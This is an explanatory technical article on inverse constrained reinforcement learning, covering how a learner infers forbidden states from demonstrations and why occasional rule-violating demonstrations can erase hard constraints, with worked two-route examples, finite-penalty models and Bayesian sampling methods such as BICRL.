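# Inferring constraints from noisy demonstrations that sometimes violate them

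## Learning constraints from behaviour, and how demonstrations go wrong

Constraint inference means working out, from a record of someone's behaviour, which states or actions were off limits to them. A learner, usually a computer program, observes a demonstrator whose goal it already knows and looks for rules that would explain why the demonstrator did not do better. The field grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward an agent is pursuing. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) argued that a simple reward together with a few hard prohibitions often describes behaviour more compactly than a reward function alone, and much of the later work starts from their formulation. Engineers want such methods because people leave rules unstated. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*,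 by Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), opens with the example of asking a friend to make toast. Nobody adds that the friend should not break the plates, but a household robot would need to be told this.

Most methods assume that every demonstration obeys the constraint. Scobee and Sastry stated this requirement and left relaxing it to future work. Seven years later, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still makes the same assumption. But real demonstrations sometimes violate the constraint. When a log shows a car exceeding a suspected speed limit, the driver may have made a mistake, or the road may have no such limit. The learner has to decide which, often without enough evidence in the log.

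### Decision processes, costs and budgets

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) includes an example, a highway driving task built from recorded traffic. At each moment the car is in a state s (its speed, its position, the gaps to nearby cars) and the driver picks an action a (how hard to accelerate, how far to steer). A transition probability p(s′|s,a) gives the chance of each next state and accounts for things outside the driver's control, such as other drivers' actions. A reward r(s,a) measures progress towards the destination. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one drive.

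A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s,a) and a budget ε. The agent now looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. One of the rules in the highway task is a speed limit of 40 metres per second. The cost is then 1 whenever the car goes faster and 0 otherwise.

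Setting ε to zero makes the constraint hard. Costs cannot be negative, so if their average is zero, no drive can exceed the limit. Setting ε above zero makes the constraint soft. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule against using more than 3 units of energy. If the rule is hard, it holds on every trajectory, but if it is soft, it holds only on average, so one trajectory may use 5 units if others use fewer. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) uses "soft" in a different sense that also allows violations. Each constraint carries a penalty, and the agent tries to keep the total penalty low.

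A prohibition and a penalty can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behaviour when rewards change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two routes to a goal. The shorter route passes through a certain state and earns 10, the longer one avoids that state and earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the longer. Forbidding the state explains this, and so does a penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it. If the reward for the longer route then falls to 8, an agent that learned the prohibition still takes it, but one that learned the penalty switches to the shorter route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty.

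### Why an empty shortcut is evidence

Evidence for a constraint comes from reward that the demonstrator could have gained but passed up. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) give an example with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but the demonstrator takes the upper one because the lower one has a lion on it, which is missing from the simulator where the learner trains. A learner given the reward function can still detect that the demonstrator gave up reward, and infer that something rules out the lower bridge without identifying what it is. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, state this inference as a rule. If a demonstration is safe and optimal, every trajectory that scores better on the task objective and meets the known constraints must violate the unknown one, since otherwise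 the demonstrator would have taken it.

If demonstrators had little reason to take an action, its absence from the demonstrations is only weak evidence that it was forbidden. In one of Scobee and Sastry's grid worlds, the true constraints ruled out moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the constraint, and the algorithm did not infer that it was forbidden.

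Inferring constraints this way depends on a known reward, which the literature calls the nominal reward. Without one, the learner cannot tell a driver who avoids a road because it is closed from a driver who dislikes it. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward or does both, and they take the reward as given to simplify the problem. Assuming a known reward is also practical. Anwar and colleagues note that designers can usually write down the "do this" part of a task easily but have trouble with the "do not do that" part. Peng and Billard (2024) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* that in robotics the reward may simply be the shortest path or time. When no formula is available, researchers can sometimes fit the reward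 beforehand. Scobee and Sastry fitted one to recordings of people walking across an empty floor, then inferred the presence of an obstacle from the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around it.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the known reward a restrictive assumption and learns individual preferences alongside the shared constraints. The criticism seems fair, because under the wrong reward, a driver who simply likes the slow lane looks like one obeying a rule.

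A learner can also explain any set of demonstrations by forbidding everything that does not appear in them. Each extra prohibition removes an alternative the demonstrators might have taken, and so makes what they did look more likely. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may choose any set of state-action pairs, forbidding everything unobserved always gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. The resulting constraint is useless, because a car that may only repeat recorded speeds and positions cannot handle a new road. Kim and colleagues observe that such a constraint forbids whatever nobody did, rather than only what is unsafe.

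The usual remedy is to prefer small constraints. Scobee and Sastry add one prohibition at a time, starting with the one that best explains the demonstrations, and stop when the next would improve the fit too little. Anwar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favours classifying behaviour as allowed. Kim and colleagues instead pool demonstrations from several tasks, because demonstrators with different destinations leave fewer safe places unvisited.

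### The ICRL loop

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) turns this reasoning into a procedure. It requires the nominal reward, a set of demonstrations and, usually, an environment or simulator for training.

1. Begin with no constraint, or with an arbitrary first guess.
2. Train a policy, called the imitation policy, to earn as much nominal reward as the current constraint allows.
3. Run that policy and compare its trajectories with the demonstrations.
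4. Tighten the constraint where the policy goes and the demonstrators do not. Loosen it where the demonstrators go.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the imitation policy behaves like the demonstrators.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the loop on a small grid in their survey. The first policy goes straight to the goal, while the demonstrator's path curves away, so the learner marks part of the straight path as forbidden. The second policy takes another shortcut, and the learner forbids part of that too. This repeats until the policy finds no more shortcuts and follows the demonstrator's path.

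A list of forbidden cells is impractical when states are continuous. Anwar and colleagues replace it with a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action, measuring how far the action is allowed in that state. Later papers write this feasibility function as φ. Training raises φ on demonstrated pairs and lowers it on pairs that the imitation policy visits. Where the two sets of pairs overlap, the updates conflict and slow learning. Gaurav and colleagues had the same problem in their version of the loop, so they gave little weight to policy trajectories that already resembled demonstrations.

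A bad demonstration distorts the learned constraint at step 4, because the procedure loosens the constraint wherever the demonstrators went without checking whether they should have been there.

### Suboptimality is not violation

A driver who drives slowly on an empty highway, at 25 metres per second, is suboptimal because they earn less reward than the rules permit, but they break no rules. A driver at 45 metres per second violates the speed limit and may well earn more reward than any law-abiding driver could.

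Researchers allowed for suboptimal demonstrations early on. Chou and colleagues define a demonstration as a trajectory that meets every constraint and has a cost of at most (1+δ) times the optimum. Peng and Billard also assume that demonstrations are feasible and suboptimal by a bounded amount, and Kim and colleagues prove guarantees that extend to suboptimal experts.

Allowing for δ means the learner draws fewer conclusions, but the ones it draws are still sound. Suppose δ is 0.1, the driver is minimising travel time, and the demonstrated drive takes 110 seconds. The best lawful drive could then take as little as 100 seconds, so a 95-second alternative must break some rule, but a 105-second alternative may be lawful. Adjusting δ doesn't solve the problem of violations, because the places on a violating trajectory may themselves be forbidden. Lapses in optimality and violations also tend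 to cause opposite errors. A pointless detour looks like a route around an obstacle, which tends to make the learner forbid too much, whereas a violation tends to make it allow too much.

### Five ways a forbidden state gets into the data

Suppose the log shows a car travelling at 43 metres per second where the learner suspects a limit of 40. That entry could have several explanations.

The driver may have slipped, meaning to stay under the limit but pressing the pedal too hard. A slip is the driver's own action, but it does not show that the speed is allowed. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) treats a few such bad examples as normal in human data. Liu and colleagues imitate slips in their benchmark by having trained agents take random actions while recording demonstrations.

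A careful demonstrator can also violate a constraint by chance. In the grid worlds of Glazier and colleagues, every action has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one, so an agent walking beside a forbidden cell sometimes lands in it. Gaurav and colleagues note that in random environments an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero. The demonstrator is responsible for the risk it chose to take, though not for the unlucky outcome. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) base their method on this distinction in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*. They count an action as allowed when its chance of leading to a forbidden state stays below a threshold, and they infer the demonstrator's risk tolerance together with the constraint.

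A sensor may also have misread the car's speed, in which case the driver did nothing wrong. Gaurav and colleagues list sensor noise among the things that a soft constraint can accommodate. The survey by Liu and colleagues groups sensor noise with randomness in the environment, which obscures the fact that only the randomness affects what happens on the road, since a sensor error changes just the log.

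A driver taking an injured passenger to hospital may break the speed limit on purpose. Glazier and colleagues begin from this kind of case, asking whether people always follow traffic rules or exceed the speed limit in an emergency. The driver is fully responsible for this deliberate trade-off, which suggests that the rule exists and that something outweighed it.

The last possibility is that the road has no limit of 40, so the learner should not treat driving at 43 as a violation. A milder version of this occurs when the data mix demonstrators who are subject to different rules, for example when a speed is forbidden for trucks but allowed for cars.

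The logged state is the same in all five cases, but the right response ranges from ignoring it to abandoning the constraint. The learner therefore needs other evidence, such as how often the state recurs and what the demonstrator could gain by entering it.

### Two mistakes, and how researchers measure them

A learner that mistakes a permitted action for a slip by the demonstrator can end up forbidding it, and the resulting policy then takes needless detours or fails at its task. The learner can also mistake a slip for permitted behaviour and allow what is forbidden, in which case the policy does what the rule was meant to prevent.

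On small grids, researchers can compare the learned constraint directly with the true one. Scobee and Sastry reported the share of inferred constraints that were not real. For larger problems, researchers usually train a policy under the learned constraint and observe its behaviour. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues measures the policy's violation rate, which is the probability that a trajectory breaks the true constraint, and its feasible reward, which is the reward collected before any violation.

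Violation rate and feasible reward can each mislead when reported alone. One highway test required a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars. A method that adds penalties for suspected violations directly to the reward broke the rule in 19% of runs, against 31% for the method that Liu and colleagues proposed. But its average feasible reward was −17.0, against 4.6 for theirs, so it achieved its lower violation rate by driving badly.

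Even together, the two measures miss some failures. A policy that briefly exceeds the limit once per drive has the same violation rate as one that stays above it throughout. Needless prohibitions don't affect the test results if they cover places where the reward never leads the policy, but they would matter if the goal changed. Both measures also require the true constraint, which nobody knows exactly for human drivers. Liu and colleagues therefore chose the limits themselves and trained software agents to respect them, and the demonstrator is a program even in the highway task.

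## Why a single violation can erase a hard constraint

Scobee and Sastry's method (posted 2019, ICLR 2020) assumes that a demonstrator may fail to maximize reward but never violates a constraint. Under that assumption, one trajectory through a region proves that the region is allowed, even if every other demonstrator avoided it. A single violation can therefore make the learner drop a true constraint.

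### How the method scores a constraint

The model of the demonstrator comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It describes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, one who favours trajectories with higher reward without always picking the best. Scobee and Sastry add a set C of forbidden state-action pairs. In an environment without randomness, the probability of a trajectory τ is then

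P(τ | C) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z(C)  if τ breaks no rule in C, and 0 otherwise.

R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory, and β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better options. With β = 1, one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR(τ)) over all trajectories that C allows, up to some maximum length, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Scobee and Sastry include β in the reward instead of writing it separately.

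β only affects the choice among permitted trajectories. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks one of them at random, with no regard for the goal, and still never breaks a rule. The model therefore has room for any amount of suboptimality but none for violations.

For a set D of N independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

P(D | C) = exp(Σ R(τ)) / Z(C)ᴺ  if C allows every demonstration, and 0 otherwise.

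Scobee and Sastry treat all constraint sets as equally plausible beforehand, so the most probable set is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. The numerator of the likelihood is the same for every C because the rewards are known and the demonstrations are fixed. The learner can therefore raise the likelihood only by forbidding trajectories, which makes Z(C) smaller. Forbidding high-reward trajectories reduces Z(C) the most because they contribute most to the sum.

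Let q(C) be the probability that a demonstrator who did not know about C would choose a trajectory that C forbids. Imposing C shrinks Z by the factor 1 − q(C), so as long as C excludes no demonstration, the log-likelihood rises by

−N ln(1 − q(C)).

A constraint that rules out 30% of what an unconstrained demonstrator would do adds 0.36 to the log-likelihood of each demonstration that satisfies it, and one that rules out 90% adds 2.3. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the largest share of that behavior without excluding any demonstration.

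The learner can calculate q(C) from the reward and the environment before seeing any data. The demonstrations affect the ranking only by ruling out the constraints they violate. The learner can no longer forbid a route once a demonstrator has taken it, whether one demonstrator did or a thousand.

### Adding prohibitions one at a time

The number of possible combinations of prohibitions grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so searching them all is impractical. Scobee and Sastry instead consider prohibitions on a single state, a single action or a single feature (a property that several states can share, such as the colour of a grid cell), and add them greedily.

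In each round, the algorithm predicts how a demonstrator would behave under the prohibitions found so far, then computes the share of predicted trips that would touch each candidate at least once. The standard calculation would count a trip three times if it crossed a cell three times. Scobee and Sastry changed it to count each trip once, since a single visit makes a trip illegal. The algorithm then adds the candidate with the largest share among those that no demonstration touches. It also forbids any action that is certain to lead into a forbidden state.

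Finding the best combination of a given size is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, but the greedy algorithm comes with a guarantee. After i rounds, the chosen prohibitions remove at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best combination of i prohibitions would remove. This minimum is 100% for one prohibition, 75% for two and 67% for six, and it never falls below 63%. The guarantee applies only to how much behaviour the prohibitions rule out, not to whether they are real. It also doesn't protect against violations, because even the best combination must allow every demonstration, including any that violate a real constraint.

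To keep the algorithm from forbidding everything unobserved, Scobee and Sastry stop it when the next prohibition would reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrations and its predictions by no more than a set threshold. KL divergence measures how poorly a predicted distribution matches an observed one. They prefer this to a threshold on the likelihood because the likelihood changes with the number of demonstrations. The survey by Liu and colleagues instead formulates the safeguard as a penalty on the size of the constraint set.

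Adding a prohibition reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − q), where q is now the share of currently predicted trips that the prohibition would rule out. With Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, the algorithm continues as long as some untouched candidate would rule out more than about 9.5% of trips. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses a similar stopping rule, gives 0.01 to 2 as the effective range for the threshold. For a single type of demonstrator, that range corresponds to ruling out between 1% and 86% of trips, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

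### Results on clean demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner and could move one cell at a time in any of eight directions. The reward was the negative of the distance travelled. Some cells also carried a "green" or "blue" feature, and the true constraints included states, actions and features. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then four state constraints.

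They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over 10 independent draws for each setting. Lower thresholds produced more false constraints, and adding demonstrations reduced their number. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the method clearly overfit. Its predictions matched the data very closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

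With more demonstrations, the algorithm is much less likely to forbid a permitted cell by mistake. Suppose a permitted cell lies on 10% of lawful trips, which is just enough for the algorithm to forbid it at a threshold of 0.1 if no demonstration crosses it. The chance that every demonstration misses the cell is about 35% with ten demonstrations, but only about 3 in 100,000 with a hundred.

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on the same grid with a method that learns finite penalties. This method did better when there were few demonstrations and about equally well when there were more. The multi-objective method was also limited by poor coverage on a 6-by-6 grid, where it learned from 20 trajectories, half from demonstrators who preferred grass and half from those who preferred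 rocks. It correctly marked the water cells as forbidden, but also marked several dry cells that nobody had visited.

In the study of volunteers walking around an obstacle, Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares, converted the recorded paths into moves between squares, and looked only for forbidden squares. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but these made trips through the rest unlikely. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the real obstacle, but might also have marked more squares outside it.

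Scobee's doctoral thesis, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), looked more closely at those three squares. The inferred constraints, including the false ones, predicted the volunteers' paths better than the true obstacle did, because they shifted the expected traffic to the left of the obstacle. Scobee concluded that the algorithm was working as intended and that some influence missing from the model may have affected how people walked. If so, the algorithm treated a preference as a prohibition. If even one volunteer had stepped on a false square, the algorithm could not have forbidden that square.

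If demonstrators never break rules, one visit to a state proves that the state is permitted, and the learner should drop any constraint against it immediately. But a learner that does this will drop a true constraint just as readily when the visit was a mistake.

### One bad trip in twenty

Suppose there are only two routes to a goal. The short route passes through a region X and has a reward of −4, while the detour avoids X and has a reward of −6. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. X is forbidden, and of 20 recorded trips, 19 take the detour and one goes through X.

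If nothing is forbidden, Z is e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶, or about 0.0208. The short route has a probability of 0.0183 / 0.0208, or 88%, and the detour has 12%. If X is forbidden, the detour is the only route left, so its probability is 100%. The table compares the two hypotheses on these trips and on a clean set of 20 detours.

| | No constraint | X forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of trips through X | 88% | 0% |
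| Log-likelihood of 20 detours | −42.5 | 0 |
| Log-likelihood of 19 detours and one trip through X | −40.5 | −∞ |

The clean data are about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as likely under the prohibition as under no constraint. Replacing one detour with a trip through X reduces the likelihood under the prohibition to zero, so "no constraint" then fits the data better.

The hypothesis that X is permitted has the higher likelihood, even though it fits the data very badly. If X were permitted, we would expect 17 or 18 of the 20 trips to use it, and the chance of seeing one or none is about 5 in 10¹⁷. This mismatch gives a KL divergence of 1.83, far above the threshold of 0.1. Only a prohibition on X could reduce the divergence, but the algorithm is no longer allowed to consider it, so it stops and returns an empty constraint set. Maximum likelihood can only select the better of the two available hypotheses,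 and neither allows for a rule that people usually obey but occasionally break.

Prior knowledge cannot preserve the constraint. A learner that began 99.9% sure that X was forbidden would become certain that it was allowed after one violation, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a likelihood of zero. More data makes the problem worse. If each trip has an independent 1% chance of slipping into X, the constraint has a 37% chance of remaining after 100 trips and a less than 1% chance after 500. Larger samples remove false constraints, as they did on the 9-by-9 grid, but they also remove true ones when demonstrators slip.

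In a larger world, a single violation may erase only part of the constraint. Suppose X is three cells wide, with a separate route worth −4 across each cell, and the one careless demonstrator crossed the middle cell. The algorithm can still forbid the two outer cells. It predicts that 32% of trips will use the first of them and, once that cell is forbidden, that 47% will use the second, both well above the threshold. The middle cell stays open, so a robot trained to maximise reward under the learned constraints will cross X there, as the careless demonstrator did.

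If the three cells share a feature, such as a colour, the same trip also rules out a prohibition on that feature, leaving the learner with a list of separate cells instead of a general rule. Scobee and Sastry warn of this kind of outcome, noting that the algorithm may learn a less restrictive set of constraints unless every demonstration respects a constraint.

Several later methods have the same weakness. McPherson and colleagues, who extended the approach to random environments, still rule out any constraint set that excludes a demonstration. The multi-objective method looks for constraints only among states that no demonstrator visited. Because all its demonstrators share the same constraints, one who prefers grass and slips into the water would lift the prohibition for those who prefer rocks too. The paper lists as a limitation the case of a speed limit that an expert generally respects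 but occasionally breaks. Anwar and colleagues start from the same likelihood but replace the all-or-nothing test with a graded score from a network.

### Discarding the bad trips

Scobee and Sastry themselves suggested softening the ban on violations, and they expected this to help most when nobody has labelled the trajectories as successes or failures.

With labels marking violations, the trip through X is easy to remove. The remaining 19 detours have a log-likelihood of 0 if X is forbidden and −40.4 if it is not, so the learner recovers the constraint with no change to the algorithm. According to Scobee's thesis, the method in effect assumes that someone has already discarded any trajectory that broke a relevant constraint. In an appendix to the original paper, Scobee and Sastry account for this filtering in random environments. If an action has a 10% chance of leading into a forbidden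 state, they assume that the trips where it does so are missing from the data, and they rescale the probabilities of the remaining outcomes to match.

It is hard to know which trips to remove. Someone who could mark every trip that broke the rule would usually know the rule already and have little need to infer it. There are exceptions, such as when a collision sensor records a crash or a demonstrator immediately reports a mistake, but an ordinary driving log contains no such marks.

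Labels that record only task success can be misleading. The trip through X reached the goal and earned −4, while the lawful trips earned −6. An engineer who kept only the highest-scoring trips would therefore keep the violation and discard the lawful trips, which hold all the evidence for the constraint.

Removing whole trajectories also becomes more wasteful as they get longer. If a demonstrator has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step, about 63% of thousand-step demonstrations will contain at least one slip. Discarding those demonstrations would remove most of the data, even though only about 0.1% of all steps are slips.

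The learner could filter the trips itself, testing each possible prohibition by dropping the trips that break it and checking how well the rest fit. But without a penalty for dropping trips, this method can justify almost any prohibition. Suppose X is permitted, and 18 of 20 people drive through it. The learner could drop those 18 trips, fit the two remaining detours perfectly, and conclude that X is forbidden.

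Limiting the number of discarded trips helps, but no single limit suits every region. If one trip in 20 visits a region, that is strong evidence of a rule against entering it when the reward would normally lead 88% of trips there, but no evidence when the reward would lead only 5% there. A good filter has to compare the observed number of visits with the number expected if the region were allowed, and apply a penalty for each trip it treats as a mistake.

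Scobee's thesis suggests borrowing from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), which builds a penalty for violations into the likelihood. The method infers rules that a whole trajectory either satisfies or breaks, such as "do not recharge while wet", and assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the rule with probability p, which may be less than 1. Let r be the probability that someone acting at random would satisfy it. Compared with random action, a trajectory that satisfies the rule is then p/r times as likely, and one that breaks it is (1 − p)/(1 − r) times as likely. Neither ratio is zero unless p is 0 or 1. The method estimates p from the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and it rejects any rule that the demonstrators satisfy less often than random action would.

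In the two-route example, p would be 0.95. Suppose someone moving at random would avoid X half the time. Each of the 19 detours then multiplies the likelihood by 1.9, and the trip through X multiplies it by 0.1. Together, these factors make the data about 20,000 times as likely under the rule "avoid X" as under no rule. Twenty clean detours would have given a factor of about a million, so the violation weakens the evidence for the rule but does not erase it. A follow-up paper, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), describes this kind of inference as robust even when errors in the demonstrations are unlabelled.

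Scobee points out that a learner built this way would still infer hard constraints. Only the assumption about the demonstrator would change, so a robot could treat X as strictly off limits even though the person it learned from once went through it. But in their calculation, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare the demonstrator with someone moving at random, which ignores how attractive the forbidden route was. In the two-route example, a driver free to use X would do so 88% of the time, not 50%, so 19 detours are much stronger evidence than the factor of 20,000 suggests.

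## Finite penalties: models in which violations can happen

Scobee and Sastry's likelihood describes how strongly a demonstrator prefers a short route to a long one, but it covers only permitted routes. A small change extends it to forbidden routes. The model subtracts a finite penalty p from the reward of any demonstrator who enters a forbidden region, instead of making entry impossible. A violation is then improbable, and its probability depends on how much the demonstrator stood to gain from it.

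### What β measures

The model keeps the hard likelihood's Boltzmann-rational rule, under which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same rule to comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off. With two options, the better one is exp(β × gap) times as likely as the worse, where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If the rewards of two lawful routes differ by 2, a demonstrator with β = 0.5 takes the worse route on 27% of trips, one with β = 1 on 12%, and one with β = 2 on fewer than 2%.

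Psychologists and economists also use the Boltzmann rule, which Jeon and colleagues derive as follows. Suppose a person settles for options that are good enough, which fall short of the best by ε on average. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the stated fact. A larger ε gives a smaller β. For two routes whose rewards differ by 2, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of 0.24 in reward per trip, and β = 0.5 to a loss of 0.54.

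The formula also requires a list of options. For a demonstration, this is implicitly every trajectory the person could have produced. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get the list wrong because nobody observes it. For example, a driver who doesn't know about a short route won't take it, even if no rule forbids it.

### The penalty that fits one violation in twenty

In the two-route example, a penalty makes the short route through X worth −4 − p to the demonstrator, against −6 for the detour. The detour is then exp(β(p − 2)) times as likely as the short route. The recorded trips split 19 to 1, so the best fit satisfies

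β(p − 2) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

At β = 1 this gives p ≈ 4.94. The log-likelihood of the 20 trips is then −3.97, compared with −40.5 with no constraint. The data are about 8 × 10¹⁵ times as likely with the penalty as with no constraint, so the careless trip no longer rules out the constraint.

It is much clearer that a penalty exists than how large it is. With β fixed at 1, an approximate 95% likelihood-based interval for p runs from 3.4 to 7.8.

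Clean data would determine the size of the penalty even less precisely. If all 20 trips took the detour, the likelihood would keep rising with p and approach the hard likelihood. At p = 10 the model already gives 20 detours a probability of 99.3%, so it would be hard to distinguish a penalty of 10 from one of 1,000 using these trips. Only a prior or an upper limit on p would keep the estimate finite.

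The estimate also depends on how many separate routes the map lists. Suppose there were ten separate detours worth −6 each. Under the Boltzmann model, an unconstrained driver would then use X on 42% of trips instead of 88%, because there are more alternatives. The same record of one violation in 20 would imply a penalty of only 2.64. If the ten detours are versions of one road that differ only by a lane change, this lower estimate is an artefact of the map.

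### A careless demonstrator or a weak constraint

The trips determine only the product β(p − 2). If β is 0.5, the same data give p ≈ 7.89. A careless demonstrator facing a heavy penalty can therefore produce the same record as a more careful one facing a light penalty. The nominal reward doesn't resolve this, because it sets the units of p but gives no information about how reliably the demonstrator pursues reward.

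The explanations make different predictions when the amount saved by the shortcut changes. The table shows what each value of β implies, including the share of trips that would cross X if the shortcut saved 4 instead of 2.

| β | Takes the worse of two lawful routes 2 apart | Penalty that fits one violation in 20 | Predicted violations if the shortcut saves 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 7.89 | 13% |
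| 1 | 12% | 4.94 | 28% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.47 | 74% |

The ambiguity matters if the learner's estimate will guide a robot on other roads, but not if the learner only has to predict the next trip between the same two points, since every row gives a 5% violation rate for that trip.

One remedy is to set β in advance, but any error in β then carries over to the penalty. A better one is to estimate β from choices that involve no constraint. Suppose the log also contains 50 occasions on which the same driver chose between two lawful routes whose rewards differed by 2. We would expect the driver to take the lower-reward route about 6 times if β = 1 and about 13 times if β = 0.5. If the driver took it 6 times, that result is about 28 times as likely under β = 1 as under β = 0.5, which suggests a penalty near 4.94.

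Trips past X with different amounts at stake also help, as the last column of the table suggests. The violation rates at two different gains give two equations, which are enough to solve for both β and p. But violations are rare, so estimating a second rate may take many trips.

Both remedies assume that one β describes all of a person's choices, which seems doubtful. Someone may be careless about fuel but very careful about pedestrians. Their lawful choices would then make them look careless overall, and the learner would overestimate the penalty needed to explain their good behaviour near pedestrians.

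### BICRL: sampling constraints and a penalty together

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) estimates both which states are forbidden and the penalty for a violation. Its method, Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL), returns a posterior distribution instead of the single best guess at the constraints that earlier algorithms returned. The posterior gives the probability of each candidate explanation given the demonstrations.

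As the survey by Liu and colleagues describes it, a candidate consists of an indicator for each state (1 for forbidden, 0 for allowed) and a penalty weight shared by all the forbidden states. The survey writes the penalty as this weight times the logarithm of a yes-or-no test of whether the action is allowed. Read literally, that is minus infinity for every forbidden action, which would make violations impossible again. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) describes the finite version, in which constraints are soft and the agent loses a fixed amount of reward each time it violates one.

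Even a 9-by-9 grid allows 2⁸¹ sets of forbidden cells, about 2 × 10²⁴, which is too many for any program to score. BICRL instead draws samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which steps from one candidate to another and spends more time on the probable ones. The procedure below combines BICRL's likelihood with the moves Papadimitriou and Brown describe for their own, similar sampler.

1. Start from random indicators and a random penalty.
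2. Propose a small change. Either flip the indicator of one randomly chosen state, or add a little random noise to the penalty.
3. Work out how a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would act if the proposal were true.
4. Multiply together the probabilities that this demonstrator would take each of the recorded actions. The product is the likelihood of the proposal.
5. Accept the proposal if it is more likely than the current candidate. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
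6. Return to step 2, and keep a record of the candidates visited.

These acceptance rules assume that every candidate was equally plausible beforehand. With an informative prior, the sampler multiplies each candidate's likelihood by its prior probability before comparing candidates.

In the two-route example with β = 1, suppose the sampler's current candidate forbids X with a penalty of 5. A proposal to raise the penalty to 6 lowers the likelihood by about a third, so the sampler accepts it 68% of the time. A proposal to allow X lowers the likelihood by a factor of nearly 10¹⁶, so the sampler practically never accepts it. After many rounds, the share of samples in which X is forbidden estimates the probability that X is forbidden. The learner can report averages like this one or the single most probable candidate.

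Step 3 uses a version of the Boltzmann rule that applies to one action at a time. It uses the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking the action, including any penalties to come, instead of the reward of a whole trajectory. The likelihood is then a product with one factor per decision, so Papadimitriou and colleagues can learn from partial trajectories and even from isolated pairs of states and actions. A slip makes only its own factor small, so in a thousand-step recording with one bad step, the other 999 decisions still count as evidence.

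Most of the method's computation is in step 3. Changing a single indicator can alter the best plan from many starting points, so a run of 10,000 proposals requires solving 10,000 planning problems. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a shortcut for sampling rewards, where the same difficulty arises.

In that paper, the sampler starts from the policy it found for the previous candidate and improves it in a few steps, which is usually enough because successive candidates differ so little. Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints in separate parts of the domain and then combines them. Papadimitriou and Brown still say that finding a new policy at each iteration takes significant computation, and their later method avoids this step by learning from ranked demonstrations.

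Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and yields safer policies. They also say it can handle suboptimal demonstrations, but a suboptimal demonstration need not violate a constraint. The better reason to expect BICRL to tolerate violations is that its likelihood never reaches zero as long as β and the penalty are finite.

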